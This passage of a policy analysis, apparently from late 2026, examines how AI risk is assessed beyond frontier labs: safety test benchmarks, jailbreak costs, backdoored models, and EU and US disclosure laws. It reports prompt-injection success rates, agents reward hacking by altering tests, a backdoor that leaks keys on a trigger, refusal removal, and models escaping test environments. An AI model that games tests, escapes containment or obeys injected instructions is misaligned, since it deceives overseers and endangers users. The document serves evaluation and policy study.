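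Amodei (2026) replied to the letter three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He agrees with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagrees that wide access to powerful AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in some fields, such as biology.

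Amodei also thinks it would do little good to ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, since legitimate companies rarely plan attacks. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models* reports that he instead wants tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so his position also suits his company. But the testing requirement would cover developers that the company ratings don't, such as Moonshot or an unknown startup, if their models were capable enough, and it wouldn't presume that openness makes a model dangerous. Amodei admits that the requirement would need worldwide support, including from China, to be fully effective.

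The two sides are partly talking about different fields. In hacking, defenders can use a model to find a flaw and fix it, sometimes within days. Saxe thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to find bugs in bulk and to monitor networks. But he also expects governments to turn open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into very powerful cyber weapons. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the short-term advantage. In biology, defenders can't patch the human immune system, and making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

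In the autumn of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since matched its hacking ability, and little seemed to have changed in the month or more since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If he was right about GLM-5.3's ability, open-weight models took about five months to catch up with Mythos, which was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. That delay is within the range UK AISI had measured for earlier models.

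"Black October" then brought a wave of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code platform GitLab. On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and still largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

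The flaws themselves could support either side, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Lambert discusses an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. He points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, so finding the flaw is only one step in an attack. But criminals are already good at getting people to click on links, and language models can help them write the messages.

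Lambert's original evidence was also weaker than it may have seemed. A month or so is a short time to judge a new model, since companies can take longer to notice a break-in, and some never announce it. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 on their own servers, investigators would also have had trouble showing that any particular model was involved.

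## Do tests of individual models fill the gap?

A model test measures how a particular AI model behaves or what it can do. Testers need access to the model but not its developer's cooperation, so they can test models from companies that ignore surveys or have never been graded. For example, the American and British governments have tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. In 2026, several other organisations published tests that compare many models on the same tasks.

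A company's grade and its models' grades can differ widely. DeepSeek got an F in the AI Safety Index, but its V3.2 model got a B in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which ranks individual models. V3.2 scored 73 out of 100, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two grades use different scales, and EuroSafeAI gives a B for any score from 65 to 79. The results don't conflict, because DeepSeek's F partly reflects missing policies, and a company that publishes very little about safety can still release a model that behaves about as well as its competitors' models on a particular set of tests.

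### What the tests measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. It measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical and biological weapons. For now it leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context.

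The index combines five evaluations, four of them public. Fortress, one of the public ones, has more than 1,000 prompts that experts wrote to get a model's help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Scale AI's *Fortress* explains that each prompt has a harmless counterpart, which reveals models that refuse too readily. OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* counts refusing one as a mistake. The other two public evaluations are CyberSecEval, on hacking, and Iris Safety. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether a model keeps refusing when someone uses common tricks to get around its safeguards.

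Artificial Analysis averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. The average gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

Suppose this is an ordinary weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds and answering harmless ones counts for one third. A model that refused every request would get 67, and one that answered every request would get 33. A model that refused all the harmful requests and answered 70% of the harmless ones would get 90, but so would a model that answered all the harmless requests and 15% of the harmful ones. The refusal rate by itself, which Artificial Analysis also plots, is therefore more useful to someone worried about misuse.

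Refusal rates don't measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. In July 2026, Far.ai estimated that effort for four closed models as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a field. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Far.ai found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

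These are not market prices. They estimate what an attacker would spend using Far.ai's own tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that an expert could probably find many more ways in. A jailbreak that somebody has already posted online costs nothing to find. Still, the gap is large, and the company grades don't reveal it. The AI Safety Index gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade, a C, for current harms, but by Far.ai's estimate OpenAI's model cost at least 50 times as much to break as Google's. (The index had considered an earlier OpenAI model.)

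AI agents can also do damage when their users ask for nothing harmful. The security company Gray Swan covers this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks on subjects ranging from chemical weapons to flattery. One benchmark measures prompt injection, the kind of attack that CAISI called hijacking when it tested GLM-5.2. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports success rates of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Whitehead (2026) explains in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that these rates show how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks.

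Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to get credit for a task without doing it. For example, an agent told to fix a program might instead alter the test that checks whether it works. Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four models are closed, so keeping the weights private doesn't prevent this problem. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* also lists the open-weight developers Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the companies with rates above 10%.

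Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat in ordinary work. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, looks more closely at what models might do on their own. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers hacking, persuasion, deception, self-replication (an AI system copying itself to other machines) and agents that pick up unsafe habits as they expand their own memory and tools. In some of the hacking tests, a model had to break into a server and find hidden text. Models quickly solved many easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning. They also had trouble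 recovering from their own errors.

The laboratory finished testing on January 31, 2026, and its finding was soon out of date. By July, Kimi K3 had completed one long attack on a simulated network.

### Which models they include, and who pays

| Test | What it measures | Models | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | 56, open-weight and closed | A benchmarking company, using a list of risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft |
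| Gray Swan | Misuse, resistance to attacks, and agents' behaviour | 78 reports, open-weight and closed | A security company that sells to AI developers |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | 4, all closed | A nonprofit |
| Liu and colleagues | Hacking, persuasion, deception and loss of control | 13: 7 open-weight, 6 closed | A research institute |

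The totals don't show how uneven the coverage is. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on its chemical and biological weapons benchmarks, but only 20 on reward hacking. It has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so a model with no bad results may have had fewer tests.

The tests do cover some developers that the AI Safety Index does not grade. The Shanghai report includes models from four of them, Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent. The two highest prompt-injection rates that Fakti.bg gives are for models from two of them, Nvidia and Moonshot.

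Liu and colleagues also tested an open-weight model and a closed model from each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Google. The AI Safety Index's benchmarks don't allow this comparison because they cover only flagship models. Open-weight models are also worth including because of how much they are used. The Shanghai report cites an estimate that they accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter in late 2025.

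Model tests can also show large differences between one company's products. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest prompt-injection rate that Fakti.bg gives, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reward-hacking rate. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A single grade for Google DeepMind can't help a customer choose between these models. Gray Swan's results are more recent than the grades and include models from November 2026.

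The organisations that run the tests have interests of their own. Gray Swan's announcement that it had raised $40 million, listed in its *Latest News*, names Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its security platform. Both also did best on its reward-hacking benchmark. The tracker links to a policy on independence, and the results could easily be genuine, but customers might hesitate to keep buying from a company that publishes bad results about them.

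Nvidia's role is harder to interpret. It worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the 17 benchmarks, and its Nemotron model then got the worst published result for prompt injection. This suggests that Nvidia didn't choose tests to flatter itself. On December 2, however, Gray Swan added results for a version of Nemotron whose name includes Cygnet, a Gray Swan product. Gray Swan therefore appears to be measuring a problem and testing its own remedy for it.

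Nvidia also helped to draw up the list of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes how Nvidia built the list into Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it launched on the same day as the index to help developers find and reduce the risks of their models. Nvidia makes open-weight models and the chips that run them, so it would benefit if customers came to see these models as safe enough for business. But Artificial Analysis tests the models without any filters, which is about the least favorable way to test them.

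Far.ai doesn't sell models, but it campaigns for stronger safeguards and has written a minimum standard that it suggests governments could use when they buy AI. Finding that a leading model costs little to break supports its case for stronger safeguards, so its estimates would be more convincing if another group got similar numbers with different tools.

### One version in one setting

In October 2026, Alice, a company that sells data for training and testing AI models, announced that AI21 had used its data to retrain Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and said this raised the model's resistance to prompt injection by 41 points. Alice was advertising its own product, and its test may differ from Gray Swan's. If the figure is roughly right, though, AI21's customers can learn little from the 94.3% rate about the model they would be using.

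Retraining can also make a model worse in ways that a tester wouldn't think to check. Liu and colleagues found that if 1–5% of the training data was flawed, models became dishonest on other subjects too. Even compressing a model to run on a smaller computer can weaken its safeguards, according to guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia that Help Net Security describes. Users of the many compressed copies on Hugging Face may wrongly assume that the original's scores still apply.

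A refusal score has an even more basic weakness for an open-weight model, because people can remove the refusals. Artificial Analysis says its method simulates how a motivated actor could use each model, so it runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. But it appears to leave their trained refusals in place, and a motivated actor would more likely download a copy that somebody had already altered to remove them. The score is better evidence of what would happen if a teenager or an ordinary business ran the original model.

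Capability tests remain more reliable than refusal tests after someone removes a model's refusals, because its abilities usually stay largely intact. Testers could also measure a model both with and without its safeguards, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers software for estimating the difference. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends testing how well a model resists abliteration before its developer publishes the weights.

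A more serious problem is that someone may have altered a model so that it passes the test. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. The altered model leaked a software project's passwords and keys when a particular trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably see nothing unusual. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

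Microsoft and Nvidia therefore recommend checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour. A developer can cryptographically sign the original file so that users can confirm their copy is identical. This detects later tampering, but not a backdoor that the original developer inserted. It also can't show whether a version changed for good reasons is safe, because that version won't match the original either.

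### Filters, and the number of attempts

A test of a closed model usually measures the model and the developer's filters together. If the model refuses 60% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of the rest, the tester sees a refusal rate of 96%. An open-weight model that refuses 80% with no filter looks worse, although its developer has trained it to refuse more often.

The 96% is still the right number for someone who wants to know what the public can get from the closed service. But it would be wrong for a company that licensed the model and ran it with different filters, and it would drop to 60% for anyone who stole the weights. The open-weight model's 80% understates how well it would do on a server with good filters. Artificial Analysis helps with this problem by looking separately at whether refusals came from the model or the service. The most useful result for an open-weight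 model might be two scores, one with recommended filters and one without.

How testers count attempts can change a result just as much. In an earlier contest, described in Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. By that measure, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

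These numbers give the chance of success for a single attempt, which could explain much of why they are so far below the tracker's 94.3%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 1 − (1 − p)^15. A 0.5% chance per attempt becomes about 7% over 15 attempts, and 8.5% becomes about 74%. This calculation is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from failures or repeat a trick that never works. The newer benchmark also uses different attacks, so the number of attempts may not be the only reason the results differ.

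Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks also report the chance of success in a single attempt. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 45% and 72%. The same single-attempt rate would be more dangerous in a self-hosted model, because no provider could ban the attacker after the first few attempts.

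Test results also depend on the attackers' skill. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 people succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. The overall rate therefore overstates what most participants could do and understates what the best could do. A public contest may also fail to attract the people with the most dangerous expertise.

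Finally, a developer can train a model to do well on a test if the questions are public. Scale AI has published 500 of the Fortress prompts and keeps others private, and Gray Swan keeps all its test questions private. Keeping questions private makes cheating harder, but outsiders then cannot easily check whether the questions are realistic or the grading is fair. Grading can be wrong. For example, one version of OR-Bench detects refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it would count a vague and useless reply as an answer if the reply contained none of them.

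### Models that nobody tests

Testers generally choose well-known models, which is sensible because a few dozen models probably account for most use of AI. But even the 78 models with Gray Swan reports are few compared with the thousands of altered models that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face, most of which are too obscure for anyone to pay for a thorough test.

The tests also mostly cover language models. Artificial Analysis plans to cover sexual images made without consent in a later version of its index, so parents and schools can't yet use it to compare image generators on this risk. Specialised biological tools would need different tests altogether.

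Testers can't download private models, such as one that a criminal group has trained for itself or one that a company has fine-tuned on its customers' records and uses only internally. The leading developers also have unreleased models, and a public test may not reflect how they run the released ones. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that Far.ai tried, but its safeguards were off when it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

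## Who is obliged to disclose the evidence a wider assessment would need?

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps private, so their assessments depend on what the developer discloses. As of December 2026, American and European laws require safety evidence mainly from developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Much of that evidence goes only to officials. The AI Safety Index's reviewers use these laws as background when they grade companies, but the laws also affect how much evidence any rating can draw on.

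### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10^23 mathematical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations. The category therefore includes many small models, as well as image generators that most company ratings leave out.

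The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. It has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public, and readers can learn little from it about how dangerous the model is.

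Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, though a provider can argue that its model is less capable than this suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, but someone has to notice the model first.

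Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests, order corrections and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A July amendment delayed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review notes that it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

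The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary a year after the duty to publish one began. Some of these companies may not have been late, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

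Chinese companies were among those that received requests, and the Commission was still reviewing the answers in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the recipients, so a rater can't tell which companies had to answer.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for businesses that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on usage, release it under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it, and not charge for it.

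Kimi K3 might not qualify. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the model's licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Even an exempt provider needs a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid testing a leading model by publishing its weights. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use the model.

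A person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives fixed thresholds of a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. Modifiers who become providers generally have to document only their own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, they take on all the systemic-risk duties.

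In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says this rule exists because many European businesses adapt existing models and the Commission doesn't want to burden them unduly for small changes. The rule comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

### Three American states

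Of the three main state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The three are so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

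A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Raters such as SaferAI therefore have documents to score even if a company would rather not publish any. A smaller frontier developer needs to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

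SB 53 treats letting others modify or copy a model as deployment, so publishing a frontier model's weights triggers the same reports as offering it through a chatbot. But the only risks a company has to write about are catastrophic ones. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, for example one involving a weapon of mass destruction, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require anything about ordinary fraud or fake nudes.

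The definition excludes information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that earlier open-weight models give the same help. This makes it harder to excuse each new release by arguing that it adds little risk.

Californian officials also receive evidence that outside testers can't get. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The public can report incidents too, and from January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents. It will be anonymised and aggregated, so a rater won't be able to use it to link an incident to a particular company.

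According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York originally planned to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the final law uses California's definition. The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it could cover a foreign developer, though collecting a fine from one might be difficult.

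Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor can read unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. This would help the AI Safety Index's reviewers, who currently take company reports on trust. However, the auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, and a compliant company could still release a dangerous model.

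| Law | Threshold for the main safety duties | In force in December 2026? | What the public sees | What mainly officials see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes | Training summary | Technical documentation, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports, risks from internal use |
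| New York RAISE Act | California's definition of covered models | No, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | Incident reports, risks from internal use |

### The federal review and open-weight models

The US government has a voluntary safety review for new AI models. Little is known about it, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the review should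 still cover them.

MacCarthy argues that a company should reduce a model's risks whether or not it makes the separate business decision to publish the weights. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet and altered another company's systems during a hacking test that an outside firm had set up wrongly. In August 2026, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the newer model skip the testing that the older one needed. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

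Critics argue that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This comparison is rather weak, because a closed developer can watch for both and ban customers who try them. A better answer is that a review can also measure the model's abilities, which usually remain after its refusals are removed. If the results are alarming, the developer can still keep the weights private.

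MacCarthy also wants Congress to make reviews compulsory eventually and to ban models that fail. Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. He adds that users need a hub such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon to run them, and both are subject to American law.

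This is fairly persuasive for a model as large as Kimi K3, which almost nobody can run at home, but much less so for a model that fits on a laptop and that thousands of people may already have. Just Security expects a ban to fail for a similar reason, but suggests that the Commerce Department could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models, using published test results as evidence. For hosts outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if it required every model to meet its safety rules to enter the American market.

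Including open-weight models in the review would help raters only if the results became public. In a Just Security article, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months.

### What China requires

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced systems for unexpected behaviour. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they are less relevant to weights that people download and run abroad.

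A developer can therefore comply fully and still publish no evidence about whether its model helps with hacking or biological weapons. In August, Just Security complained that Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish much documentation. This was somewhat too sweeping even then, because Z.ai published results from hacking tests of GLM-5.3 that month. Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. But both companies chose what to publish, and either could stop publishing.

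### One altered model under these rules

Suppose a Chinese company trains a language model on 33 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. The model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Training it takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American states' threshold.

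Three people in France then fine-tune the model on 10 million tokens of examples in which it agrees to harmful requests. They upload the result to a hub, and a hosting company offers it to customers as a chatbot. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, which is about a millionth of the amount that would make the team a provider under the EU guidelines.

| Party | Duties in the EU | Duties under California's SB 53 |
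|---|---|---|
| The team | None as a model provider | None |
| Original developer | All systemic-risk duties for the original model | None, because the model is below 10^26 operations |
| Hub | None as a model provider, though it may have duties as an online platform | None |
| Host | Must make sure users know they are dealing with AI and mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated | None |

The AI Act requires the original developer to assess risks from the model's use as well as its development, so it should have considered misuse before it published the weights. But neither the developer nor anyone else has to test the team's version, and the developer may not know it exists.

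The result for the team would be the same in California if training the original model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then cover the original developer but not the team, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself used. The hub and the host would have no duties because neither trained the model.

A host may leave safety to the customer. Microsoft once announced that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it. According to Just Security, Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, and that evaluating them is the customer's job.

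The team would face more legal trouble if it had altered an image model to make fake nudes of real people. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed for this, whatever their size. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone counts as a "system", and the Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft.

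On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps from spreading, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It made the request under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. None of the four services is mainly a model hub, although hubs host many of the models that can make such images. The hubs' own content policies restrict the team's upload more than any of the disclosure laws do.

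### The case for thresholds, and what they miss

Legislators chose these thresholds partly to protect small companies. The California Legislature writes in SB 53 that it wants to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A computing threshold also lets developers estimate before training whether the law will apply to them, which they can't do with a threshold based on the finished model's capabilities.

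Detailed duties on everyone who alters a model would also be very hard to enforce. 10a Labs found 1,055 accounts publishing original models with weakened safeguards. If each had to submit a risk assessment, the Commission's 36 evaluators would have about 29 each to read, and the people with the worst intentions probably wouldn't submit one. A small business that had fine-tuned a model for its customer service would be more likely to comply, but the cost might make it abandon the project.

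But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Teaching a model a new language can take far more computing than removing its refusals, so the rule on modifiers is more likely to apply to the harmless project. A moderate change to the one-third threshold wouldn't change this, because the team in the example was below it by a factor of a million.

Thresholds for original models also go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the EU's 10^25 threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, and a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A higher threshold would let the small evaluation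 team focus on fewer models, but it would also free some open-weight developers from having to test for severe risks, even though their models may be only months behind the best closed ones.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. But the department must keep those definitions focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so its review is unlikely to extend the law to small ones. Until the legislature extends it, California only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their less powerful models, and asks nothing of developers that have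 never trained a frontier model.

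## What would an assessment of all AI sources need to cover?

Disclosure laws and company ratings mainly produce evidence about the largest developers. An assessment of every source of AI harm would also need data from model hubs, hosting firms, banks, hospitals and ordinary people. No single organisation has all of this data, so several would have to share the work. The table lists five things worth measuring.

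| What to measure | Unit | Who holds the data | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models | Test results per model, with safeguards and without | Anyone, for open-weight models; developers, for closed ones | Tests of a few dozen well-known models |
| Modified models | Number of models, and of people who use them | Hubs, hosts and catalogues; nobody, for private use | Keyword counts and download totals |
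| Hubs, hosts and application makers | Time taken to act on reports; share of rule-breaking models still available | The companies, though outsiders can check a sample | Press investigations and occasional audits |
| Harm | Victims, money lost and systems breached, relative to population | Police, banks, insurers, hospitals and victims | Separate records with different definitions |
| Readiness | Time to detect, stop or recover from a particular attack | The organisations that would have to respond | Little that is comparable, and no agreed definition |

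### Every model above a capability bar

Testers could screen models from any developer with short, inexpensive tests and run the full set only on those that score above a threshold. Popularity would be a poor substitute for that threshold. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and size is still a rough guide to ability. Each kind of harm needs its own threshold, because a model that is far too weak to write an exploit may still copy someone's voice convincingly.

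Testers would assess each model above the bar twice, once as released and once without its safeguards. They would try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves, but would need the developer to switch off those of a closed model. Testing a closed model without safeguards would show what someone who stole the weights could do with them, and what the developer's own staff may be running internally.

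Few developers publish the second kind of result. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for popular models that ten organisations released in 2025. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss covered tests of deliberate tampering, though the other organisations may have run such tests without reporting them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released up to April 2026. One family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

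Outsiders can fill much of this gap because they can download the weights. But according to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers make it legally or technically harder for researchers to test safeguards in good faith.

These tests could mislead mainly by underestimating what a model can do. A little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than advertised. People can also remove safeguards by merging two models, deleting some of a model's parameters or compressing it. A safeguard that survives one method may fail against another, and Casper and colleagues point out that trying every combination would take too much computing. Testers should also let the model search for information. In one experiment, a model that had never learned about biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper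 containing the answer.

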